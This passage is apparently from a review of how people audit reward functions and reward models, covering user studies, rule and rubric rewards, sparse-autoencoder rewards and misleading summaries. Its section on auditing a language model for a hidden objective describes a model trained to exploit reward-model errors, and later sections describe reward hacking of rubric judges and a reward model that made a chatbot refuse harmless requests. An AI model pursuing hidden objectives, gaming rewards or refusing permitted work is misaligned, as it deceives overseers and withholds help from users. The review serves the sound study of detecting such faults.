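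This model is like the linear reward function, except that each feature has a curve fᵢ instead of a single weight. A reader can see from the curve for age how much each age adds to the score. The other five worked with a more complex model and SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

The researchers altered the data to include common problems and asked a question related to each one. They counted a problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion or suspicion, or called for more testing.

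| Problem | What the question asked | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| The age of a tenth of high earners replaced with 38, the average | How age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | How type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate features | How each version relates to income | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | How working hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
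| Data from 1994 | Whether the model would work well on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors to learn from | How to improve the model, given 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

For the first four problems, people succeeded in 11 of 44 attempts (25%), even though the scoring rule was generous and the question pointed to the right feature each time. One person using the additive model saw that age 38 had an unusually large effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

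People did much better on the last two problems, where the question came closer to naming what was wrong. "Would this work today?" encourages people to object, whereas they can answer "Does age affect income?" by describing the curve. However, people could answer the question about old data from general knowledge, without finding anything in a chart, so the study can't separate the effect of a better question from that of an easier problem.

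Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Around half saw normal charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts reduced people's confidence that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group expressed suspicion about the data, model or tool, and the number who did was not significantly different between the groups. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model highly for readiness to deploy.

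People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and reported less mental effort than people who saw SHAP's, but they weren't significantly more likely to voice suspicions. The apartment experiments also found that making a model easier to follow did not reliably make people more critical of it.

A different team, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), tested whether such tools help at all. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, they asked 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Those with an ordinary set-up got 59% right, while the four groups with interpretability tools averaged 41% to 44%. In two of those four groups, the underlying model was a readable additive one.

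The group without the tools also took about 20 minutes, compared with three to five for the group with them. The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for plausible answers. The experiment didn't fix how long people worked, so the extra time may explain much of the difference in accuracy. It also measured how accurately people answered questions about the data and model, not whether they could find an unexpected fault. A reviewer who read the charts quickly and then had to keep checking them for another 15 minutes might do better than either group.

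### Rewards with only a few terms

A short reward can still contain serious mistakes. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched reinforcement learning experts design rewards for the hunger-and-thirst game described earlier. The experts tended to judge how good each situation was by itself, but a learning agent is trained to maximise the total reward over many steps. Some of their rewards therefore encouraged the wrong behaviour.

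A numerical version of the earlier example, in which an agent stays beside the water, shows how easy this is to miss. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. The order looks sensible. An agent that stays by the water and never eats earns about 100 points over 200 steps. Suppose a second agent travels between food and water, and is neither hungry nor thirsty for 30% of the steps, only hungry for another 30%, and thirsty for the rest. It earns 60 + 30 = 90 points, less than the first agent, even though it behaves as the designer wanted.

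Booth and colleagues also found that designers could fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm, adjusting it until that algorithm performed well. The same reward could work poorly with another algorithm. Watching a single trained agent would not reveal this fault, because the agent's behaviour looks fine.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They developed eight simple checks and found flaws in almost every reward they could test. One check asks how much risk of a crash the reward would accept to avoid leaving the car parked. In the earlier driving example, a safe trip earned 10, staying parked earned 0 and a crash cost 50. If p is the probability of a crash, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

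$$10(1-p) - 50p = 0$$

which gives p = 1/6. The reward would favour driving even if the car crashed on one trip in seven. Nobody has to read more than three numbers to find this, but they do have to ask the right question.

The driving study suggests that specific checks can expose faults that designers leave in short rewards. It doesn't measure how much the checks help, because no comparison group reviewed the same rewards without the checks. The original designers may have spent little time looking for such faults, and were probably more concerned with getting a car to learn than with auditing its reward.

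Looking at the reasons for a score can also reveal faults that don't appear in the available examples. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein imagine a car that learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The data contain no dogs on their own, so a reward for stopping only when a person and a dog appear together would fit as well as one for stopping when either appears. The proposed software shows a tester how much each feature contributes to the reward. If the dog contributes almost nothing, the tester can object before the car meets a dog alone.

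The method relies on the tester recognising faulty reasoning. This is a demanding assumption, because people in the studies of heat maps and income models often accepted a model even after seeing a suspicious explanation.

Another approach shows people examples instead of feature contributions. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert generate pairs of short behaviours that start from the same point but earn different rewards. For example, a car that swerves and scores less than one that drives straight suggests a penalty for swerving. The pairs helped a neural network, standing in for a person, predict the reward for new behaviours, although imperfectly. This shows that the pairs contain useful information, but not that a person would use them to spot a fault in the reward model.

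### Auditing a language model for a hidden objective

The planted faults so far were in image classifiers and models of income. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) tested a language model trained to have a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers first taught the model about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded.

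Four teams tried to find concerning behaviour in the model, and its cause, without knowing the model's objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

The successful teams' methods included searching sparse-autoencoder features, probing the model with unusual prompts and analysing the training data. Feature search provided useful clues, but the game doesn't show that it was necessary. The teams with access to the model's features also had documents describing the reward-model errors, and could have made the same discovery by searching the text.

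With only four teams, chance is also hard to rule out. If access made no difference and one team failed, it would be the team with the least access a quarter of the time. Because the teams knew they were taking part in an audit, they had a reason to follow up on the kind of oddities that the data scientists in the income study explained away.

The result is encouraging for debugging because most teams found the cause of the fault without starting from a description of it. But the teams were made up of skilled researchers, who had several tools and much more time than the participants in most of the other experiments. None had to read a complete list of features. They could form a suspicion, search for evidence and test it, which is a different task from checking every weight.

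### Searching through thousands of features

Software can help by ranking features in the order they deserve attention. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool for inspecting models that sort text into categories. Their example model labelled news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology. Its sparse autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which eight were active on each token, so an article of 50 tokens could activate up to 400 different features.

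The tool ranks features by the model's results on the articles that activate them. For example, a user can look up which features most often activate on science articles that the model labelled as business. The user then sees snippets of text that activate a feature and can type in new text to test the feature.

Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability each explored the news model for 30 minutes and then gave an interview. They generally found the rankings clear and helpful but had more trouble working out what the features meant. Some features had no obvious meaning. A snippet that activated a feature in its original article sometimes failed to do so when a student typed it in alone, because other words in the article had influenced the result.

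The students also couldn't always tell whether the model was wrong. Some features with high error rates appeared on snippets that could reasonably have belonged to either category, and without the full article, the students couldn't check whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. An auditor of a reward model would face the same question when a feature often appears on answers where the model disagrees with human judges.

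The researchers planted no fault and had no comparison group, so the study gives no detection rate. Its rankings show which features accompany errors, but those features may not cause them. For instance, long articles might activate more features and also be harder to classify. The tool narrows the search from thousands of features to a few candidates, but a reviewer still has to test them.

Most of the students wanted to see all the features active on a given text, and some wanted to study groups of features that appear together. These requests conflict with the aim of showing people less. A ranked list makes it easier to choose where to begin, but students who found a suspicious feature often needed more context to understand it.

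### Pointing to the feature in doubt

The robot study by Merker and colleagues compared a direct pointer with watching the behaviour. The robot had learned to carry a mug from demonstrations that left one feature of its reward poorly specified. The software uses this model of a human demonstrator:

$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here ξ is a path for the robot, φᵢ(ξ) is the total value of feature i along it, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they gave it while demonstrating. The weight and the attention appear only as a product, so you can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the person didn't care about a feature or forgot about it.

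Twelve people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for a demonstration without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the right one. All participants already knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid people and electronics.

People overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the feature after hearing its name. After watching the robot, they often misidentified the feature causing the problem, even though they could see the faulty behaviour and knew all four possible causes. This is the study's clearest evidence on debugging.

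The effect on the learned reward was smaller and harder to interpret. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible performance, naming the feature improved the robot's performance by 0.021. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot (p < 0.001 for both comparisons with naming).

Much of this difference came from how the software used the demonstrations. When its input included which feature people had heard about, it gave that feature more weight. Without this adjustment, performance in the naming condition fell by 0.017, much as it did in the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). Pointing people to a feature changed what they concentrated on, but the experiment provides little evidence that their demonstrations alone taught the robot more.

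Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload either. Five people preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

In one version of the paper's simulations, a language model first removed irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, from a list of eight. This doesn't show that shorter lists work better, because the researchers compared their method with random questions, not with the same method using all eight features, and because simulated demonstrators don't get distracted by a long list.

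The pointer also made some demonstrations less consistent. When the robot asked about its distance from a person, participants' average distances from the laptop varied more than three times as much as they did without guidance. The instructions told people to focus on the named feature, and they paid less attention to the others. Participants also interpreted the request differently. When asked to show how to handle distance to the laptop, some moved as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe distance that was closer than before.

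A reviewer told to suspect length might examine it carefully and overlook a bad weight on agreement. The hints in the robot study always named the correct feature, so the study doesn't show how much a wrong hint would hurt. In an audit, nobody knows the fault in advance, so some hints will be wrong.

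## What current reward models give a reviewer to read

Most of the lists in these experiments were short, with easily named features such as bathrooms, thirst or a sofa in a photograph. A reward for a language model needs features like "helpful" or "judgmental", and a person or a program has to decide how far each one applies to an answer. A reviewer then reads three things for each feature, any of which can be wrong: its weight, its value for the answer, and its label, a few words describing what it measures.

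Developers have built lists of reward model features from ratings, rules, checklists and the internal activity of a language model. The lists range from 19 features to more than 65,000.

### Ratings with names

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built from existing ratings of answers. A linear layer on top of a language model with 8 billion parameters predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code style. A second network, called the gating network, assigns each rating a weight based on the prompt. The weights are positive and add up to 1. This weighting is meant to make safety count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and helpfulness count for more when it asks for help with mathematics.

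All 19 features have a weight on every prompt, though some weights may be tiny. The predicted ratings fall on a continuous scale, so practically all 19 features are also active on every answer. The gating network doesn't take the answer as input, so two answers to the same prompt share the same weights, and a reviewer can compare them with an ordinary weighted sum. But the weights can change from one prompt to the next, and nobody can read the reasons from the gating network.

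A correction for length makes the weights harder to interpret. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtracted some of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

$$R = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i r_v\big) = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_v$$

Here gᵢ(x) is the weight of rating i on prompt x, rᵢ is the predicted rating, r_v is the verbosity rating, and λᵢ is a constant chosen to remove the correlation with verbosity. The second form shows a penalty on verbosity that is not among the 19 weights. For example, if every λᵢ were 0.5, the penalty would be 0.5, almost ten times the average weight of 1/19.

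The labels come from the datasets that supplied the ratings. Two of the 19 labels are called "helpfulness". Two hundred annotators in the United States rated the answers for one, and GPT-4 rated them for the other under different instructions, so Wang and colleagues kept both. A reviewer who sees a high weight on helpfulness needs to know which dataset's definition it reflects.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. An ordinary reward model with the same underlying network scored 83.6, so readable ratings didn't reduce accuracy. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict a score or find a fault. They support interpretability only by arguing that a person could see the bias if a score were 40% helpfulness and 60% length.

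### Rules and a grader

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wrote their features by hand in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They turned a safety policy into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it contains judgmental language. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. The software also multiplies these probabilities to get five broader features, such as "ideal" and "disallowed".

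That makes 26 features, but no answer uses all of them. The reward has 20 features for prompts that call for a firm refusal, 23 for prompts about self-harm that call for a gentler one, and 18 for prompts the chatbot should simply answer. Each feature is a probability, so nearly all are slightly above zero and count as active, even if only a few matter. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

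The first term is the score of an ordinary reward model, which a reviewer can't read. The rules added to it are readable, but they contain interactions, because a change in one statement also changes the broader features computed from it.

A reviewer could also be looking at the wrong list. Software classifies each prompt by the kind of response it calls for, and human labellers disagreed with it on 15% of the prompts it marked as safe to answer. On those prompts, a reviewer could find every weight and value correct even though the list shouldn't apply.

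Mu and colleagues checked four graders of different sizes against 518 answers they had labelled themselves. The largest was right 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest grader's accuracy ranged from 82.9% on whether an answer fully complies with the request to 99.6% on threatening language. They had used the same labelled answers to tune the grader's instructions, so these figures may somewhat overstate the graders' accuracy.

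The highest accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. The smallest grader was right about threatening language in only 2.85% of cases, which is the score it would get by labelling every answer threatening if about 3% of them were. In that case, a grader that labelled none of them threatening would be right about 97% of the time. For rare faults, a reviewer needs to know how many the grader catches, and average accuracy doesn't show this.

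A reward can also rank answers well when one of its labels is wrong most of the time. The second-largest grader was correct about "additional content" in only 10% of cases, yet the reward using that grader ranked a worse answer above the ideal firm refusal in just 0.57% of comparisons. This is possible because the fitting procedure searches for weights that give the right ranking, whatever the grader's numbers mean, and a probability can help to rank answers even when it falls on the wrong side of 50%.

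People who knew the safety policy judged the finished chatbot's answers, but nobody tested whether people could predict or audit the reward itself. In the one debugging case the paper describes, a conventional reward model trained on human comparisons led the chatbot to refuse every harmless request in the evaluation. The team found this only after training and traced it to a shortage of low-ranked refusals in the data. Mu and colleagues say such mistakes are much quicker to correct in rules, which is plausible but rests on their own experience.

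### A checklist for every prompt

Fixed rules suit refusals better than medical questions, where a good answer depends on the case. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, each marked essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

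$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Because of the division, the word "essential" has no fixed value. An essential criterion is worth a seventh of the reward in a rubric of seven essential criteria, and a twentieth in a rubric of twenty.

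A reviewer can easily read one rubric. But the medical and scientific datasets have about 20,000 prompts each, which implies between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria per subject. Many must be similar, but the reviewer can't know which ones are odd without reading them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a single checklist for all prompts, which a reviewer could read in full, but it performed worse because it missed the requirements of particular prompts.

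Giving the whole rubric to a judge model and asking for one score from 1 to 10 produced the strongest results overall, better than the readable sum. A reviewer can still read the criteria, but the judge model determines how much each one counts, and those weights aren't stated.

Rubrics written by language models worked about as well as rubrics written by people. On a set of medical conversations, chatbots trained with model-written rubrics scored 35.9%, and those trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. The score fell to 32.0% when the rubric writer had no reference answer. These scores measure how well the chatbots performed after training, not whether a person reading the rubrics would notice a bad criterion.

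Researchers have since moved further from the plain sum:

- In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, an answer that falls into a listed pitfall loses the credit it earned elsewhere. The model that checks the criteria doesn't see the image.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) merges criteria proposed by several models and marks which ones software can check against a known target. The marks could help a reviewer decide which verdicts to doubt.
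- Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam scoring. A network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and the reward is the level of quality that best fits the pattern of verdicts.

In the standard logistic form of that exam model, the verdicts on a fixed set of criteria affect the estimate only through a weighted sum. A reviewer could therefore still treat the sharpness values as weights, but would have to accept that a network produced them.

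### When the verdict on a clear criterion is wrong

Verdicts can be unreliable even when a rubric's criteria are clear. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judge models with a panel of three stronger ones and found agreement ranging from 62% to 93%. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. On the scientific prompts, it gave credit when the panel did not for almost 20% of all criteria. The panel isn't a perfect standard, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

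These figures describe answers from a model before rubric training. Training then favours whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini, as judge, marked as satisfied by a chatbot for the first time since the previous checkpoint. In medicine, all three panel members rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. An accuracy check made before training can therefore badly overstate how reliable the labels are on the trained model's answers.

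In about a third of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it credited something the answer had only implied or had left out. In most of the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The mix was nearly the same for the weak and strong judges, so a reviewer can look for these specific mistakes, starting with criteria that contain the word "and".

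Even the strong judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges with the rubric rated the trained chatbot above the original, but judges without it did the reverse. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A reviewer who confirmed every verdict would have missed these declines.

### A dictionary behind every score

A sparse autoencoder removes the need to choose features in advance. The reward model of Zhang and colleagues, called SARM, works in these steps:

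1. A language model reads the prompt and answer as far as its middle layer, and the developers discard the later layers.
2. The autoencoder takes the hidden state at the last token and computes a value for every feature in its dictionary.
3. It keeps the largest values, at most 192 in the version with 65,536 features, and sets the others to zero.
4. A linear head multiplies each remaining value by a weight and adds up the results.

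The researchers first train the autoencoder on the ends of sentences in general text. They then freeze it and train the linear head and the layers below the autoencoder on ordinary comparisons between answers, so nobody has to rate anything for honesty or style.

The reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536} w_i\, z_i(x,y) = \sum_{i \in A(x,y)} w_i\, z_i(x,y)$$

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and A(x, y) is the set of active features. The two sums are equal because an inactive feature contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The second sum has at most 192 terms, so the list for one answer is complete and exact, but the reward as a whole depends on all 65,536 weights.

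Reading the lists for a sample of answers is a slow way to cover the dictionary. Even if no two answers shared a feature, a reviewer would need 342 answers to see every feature once. Real answers share many features, so most rare features would take far longer to appear. A sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing a feature that is active on one answer in 10,000. Reading the dictionary directly, at a minute per feature, would take about 27 forty-hour weeks.

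A smaller version, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, has 49,152 features, of which 144 can be active. Zhang and colleagues also tested it with 48 active features, and it scored 62.0 on RewardBench 2, a later edition of the test, compared with 62.5 for 144. The developer can therefore largely choose how long the list for one answer is, but these scores don't show whether a shorter list helps the reviewer. The best version scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3.

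### A scorecard for a reconstructed reward

SARM has to be readable from the start. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a readable reward after training, without access to the original. They collect answers to the same prompts from a chatbot before and after reward training. They then train a new network to score one answer from the trained chatbot above four from the earlier version. Its scores approximate what the training rewarded.

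A sparse autoencoder then breaks down the new network's last hidden state, giving

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i f_i(x,y) + c, \qquad \omega_i = w_{\text{head}} \cdot d_i$$

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction in the hidden state, w_head contains the weights of the network's linear head, and c is a constant. The formula resembles SARM's sum, but its total is an approximation of an approximation of the original reward. In tests on five known reward models, the reconstructed reward agreed with the original on 84% to 88% of comparisons. Its rank correlation with the original ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and was lowest for ArmoRM. The scorecard could therefore include faults that come from the reconstruction and omit faults in the original model.

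Beigi and colleagues give a reviewer only the suspect features to read. To find them, they take about 100 to 500 answers known to exploit the reward and pick out the features that contribute at least two standard deviations more to these answers than usual. For a reward that favoured length, this produced 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. For one that favoured excessive caution, it produced 19 features in three groups. Penalising the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, which is good evidence that the method found something relevant to the chatbot's behaviour. But the method needs examples of a fault, so it can't find kinds of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

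The feature counts of these reward models differ mainly in how much stays hidden when a reviewer looks at one answer:

| Reward model | Features in total | With a weight on one prompt | Active on one answer | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 19 | 19 | About 19 | Rating datasets |
| OpenAI's rules | 26, plus an opaque score | 18 to 23 | 18 to 23, many near zero | Researchers |
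| Rubrics for one subject | About 140,000 to 400,000 | 7 to 20 | At most 20 | Language models |
| SARM, smaller version | 49,152 | Practically all | At most 144 | GPT-4o |
| SARM, larger version | 65,536 | Practically all | At most 192 | GPT-4o |
| IR³ scorecard | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | GPT-4o |

### Labels written after the fact

Ratings, rules and rubrics start with a label, such as "contains an apology", and a model then scores answers for it. Anyone can check a score by reading the answer. A sparse autoencoder produces features without labels, so a person or another model has to guess what each one means.

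Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a set of answers, recorded the passages that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. GPT-4o also scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistent its passages were. Some features never became active on those answers, so they have no label.

Some of the published labels fit their own examples poorly. One feature with a large positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three examples is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so the feature may partly reward polite endings. Two other features, labeled "Calculations and programming" and "General advice", share the same sentence about reusable code as an example. These are only a few of tens of thousands of features, but the researchers chose them to illustrate how readable the features are.

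The consistency score can't settle such doubts, because GPT-4o scores the same passages it used to write the label, and all of them activated the feature. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a passage fits the label without activating the feature. In a stricter test, a person would use the label to sort new passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

Zhang and colleagues ran one test of a feature's effect. When they changed the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers, scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. The result shows where the feature is active, since changing a weight can only affect answers that activate the feature. It is weaker evidence for any particular description of the feature.

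In the earlier example, answer B earned 0.8 for agreeing with the user's mistaken guess. Suppose that feature were wrongly labelled "respectful tone", because the users in GPT-4o's sample happened to be right and the answers agreed with them politely. A reviewer would multiply each weight by its activation, add up the terms and correctly get 3.2. They would also approve the weight, since rewarding respect seems reasonable, and the audit would miss the reward for flattery. An answer that corrected the user respectfully would expose the mistake, because the feature would be inactive on it.

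This reviewer would get a perfect score on a simulation test that supplies the activations. For the test to check the labels as well, the reviewer has to work out the activations from the text of the answer.

The labels on the IR³ scorecard may also be too narrow. GPT-4o wrote them from the 100 passages that activated each suspect feature most strongly, all taken from answers already known to exploit the reward. It could therefore label a feature "needless caveats" when the feature responds to caveats of every kind, and penalising that feature would discourage useful warnings too.

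Developers can avoid guessing by choosing a concept first and then looking for it inside the network. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels. The researchers then checked whether the probes were calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% should be positive. This tests a label far more directly than a consistency score does, although the standard is still another model's judgement. Their reward multiplies the probe's output by ratings of legibility and substance, so a low value for any of the three lowers the whole reward.

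Like the work on ArmoRM and OpenAI's rules, SARM and IR³ did not test whether people could simulate or audit the reward. The evidence for calling the reward "interpretable" consists of selected examples, automated scores and the effects of changing features.

### Looking inside production reward models

Most reward models in use weren't designed for people to read. The *reward-lens* library offers several ways to examine them, and its creator tried it on two models with public weights, ArmoRM and one from Skywork.

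The library can split the Skywork score exactly into a constant and 65 contributions, one from the model's input and two from each of its 32 layers. The list is short, but its entries have names like "layer 31", from which a reviewer can learn nothing about length or flattery. The contributions also predicted causal effects poorly. For one pair of answers, the last layers contributed most, but swapping activity between the two answers had the largest effect in the first layers. Across three pairs, too few for a precise estimate, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

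Named concepts are more useful to a reviewer, but they bring back the problem of labels. The library's author derived directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts and added each one to the model's hidden state. All six raised Skywork's reward, including confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites. The directions may share something else that the model rewards, such as general fluency. Adding "agreement" raised the reward most, yet Skywork strongly penalised sycophancy in a separate test with two pairs of answers. A reviewer who saw only one of these results could be misled.

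The direct tests of bias are easier to interpret because they compare the scores of whole answers. They suggested that ArmoRM rewards a confident tone and Skywork penalises it. But the library includes only one to three pairs for each bias, and its documentation recommends that users supply their own.

Running time limits what a reviewer can check. On one high-end GPU, splitting the score for a pair of answers takes about 10 seconds, while measuring the effect of every component takes about half an hour. The library can also split a reward into sparse-autoencoder features, but its author has not yet tried this on either model. A reviewer would need access to the weights to use any of these methods on the leading labs' private reward models.

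## When showing fewer features helps the reviewer

Developers can shorten a long list of reward features, such as SARM's, in four ways. They can train a new reward that uses fewer features, or keep the large reward and show the reviewer a short summary. They can also group several features into an abstraction, which the reviewer reads as one item. Finally, they can rewrite the reward in a simpler form that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as Jenner and Gleave (2022) propose in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*.

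"Sparsification" can mean training a reward model on fewer features or showing the reviewer fewer, so the two are easy to confuse. Training without a length feature stops the model from rewarding long answers, but if length is only left out of a summary, the model still rewards them and the reviewer doesn't see it.

### Summaries that pick the wrong winner

In the earlier example, the full reward puts the long, half-wrong answer B ahead of the short, accurate answer A. The table shows what a reviewer would calculate from a summary that leaves out one of the four features.

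| Feature left out | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.8 | 3.2 | B |
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | B |
| Agreement with the user | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | A |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | B |
| Length | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | A |

Dropping length reverses the winner, even though length has the smallest weight. A reviewer who saw a summary without length would wrongly think the accurate answer gets the higher reward. Dropping accuracy, the feature with the largest weight, keeps the right winner but hides the main point in A's favour. Politeness is safe to omit here because both answers are equally polite.

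To find the general condition for a reversal, split the gap between the answers into the part that comes from the shown features, S, and the part that comes from the hidden ones, H:

$$R(B) - R(A) = \underbrace{\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\big(\phi_i(B) - \phi_i(A)\big)}_{G_S} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\,\big(\phi_i(B) - \phi_i(A)\big)}_{G_H}$$

The summary reverses the winner when G_S and G_H have opposite signs and G_H has the larger absolute value. Without length, G_S is −0.2 and G_H is +0.6, so the hidden part determines the winner.

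Developers can also work out in advance how much damage the hidden features could do. If rᵢ is the largest difference in feature i between any two answers, then

$$|G_H| \le \sum_{i \in H} |w_i|\, r_i$$

and the summary names the right winner whenever the visible gap is larger than this sum. If answers run from 100 to 700 words, length has a range of six units and can shift the gap by up to 1.8. That is nearly as much as accuracy, at 2.0, and far more than agreement (0.8) or politeness (0.5). A summary should therefore choose features by weight times range, not by weight alone.

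Software that has the full reward can also add one line to the summary with the combined total of everything it leaves out. In this case the line would read 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. The reviewer would then get the right totals from a short list and would know that something left off the list had decided the result.

### Fidelity before and after training

A summary's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the full reward, can be high on ordinary answers but fall during training. Suppose a summary hides 40 features, each with a weight of 0.05 and a value of 0 or 1. Each appears in 5% of ordinary answers, independently of the others. An ordinary answer then has about two of them, worth 0.1 in total, and the hidden totals of two such answers typically differ by about 0.1. If the visible part of the score has a standard deviation of 1, the summary accounts for more than 99% of the variation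 in the full reward.

Training can make the hidden features more common too. An answer with all 40 hidden features earns 2.0 more than an answer with none, which is enough to offset getting every fact wrong. The fidelity figure was correct for the answers used to calculate it, but the trained system writes answers that were almost absent from that sample, even though the reward hasn't changed.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) provides some evidence for the general concern. It describes tests of neural networks in simplified form, for example with some internal representations reduced to their main directions. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on unfamiliar data, such as code in a programming language that was new to the model. Nothing in these tests was trained to exploit the simplification, and such training would probably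 widen the gap.

If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified stand-in for a network, the network itself may still have one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. The same caution applies to the IR³ scorecard because it describes a reconstructed reward, although Beigi and colleagues train their autoencoder to keep errors small in the direction that determines the score.

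A summary can mislead even when its fidelity is perfect. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* and explain that if the hidden features can be worked out from the visible ones, a summary can match every output while naming the wrong causes. Suppose the test answers that agree with the user are exactly the ones that open with thanks. A summary that lists "opens with thanks" at 0.8 and omits agreement would then reproduce every score. A reviewer would probably approve it, and the chatbot could later learn to agree with users without thanking them.

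Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how leaving features out of a summary affects the trust of experts in law and criminal justice. They built a classifier that used race and gender to decide which defendants were too risky for bail. They then generated a summary that mentioned acceptable features, such as previous jail time, but left out race and gender. Experts who saw the summary were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier than experts who saw its actual rules. They designed the summary to deceive, so the result doesn't show how often an honest summary would mislead people. But an honest method that keeps only the features with the largest effects could also leave out race and gender by accident.

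### Matching the explanation to the task

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested when short explanations help. Each explanation was a list of features with weights for one case. The researchers varied three properties of the lists:

- A sparse explanation has few non-zero weights, in this study two.
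- A faithful explanation closely reproduces the model's output on the case and others near it.
- A robust explanation changes little from one case to a similar one.

They also tested explanations that were both sparse and robust.

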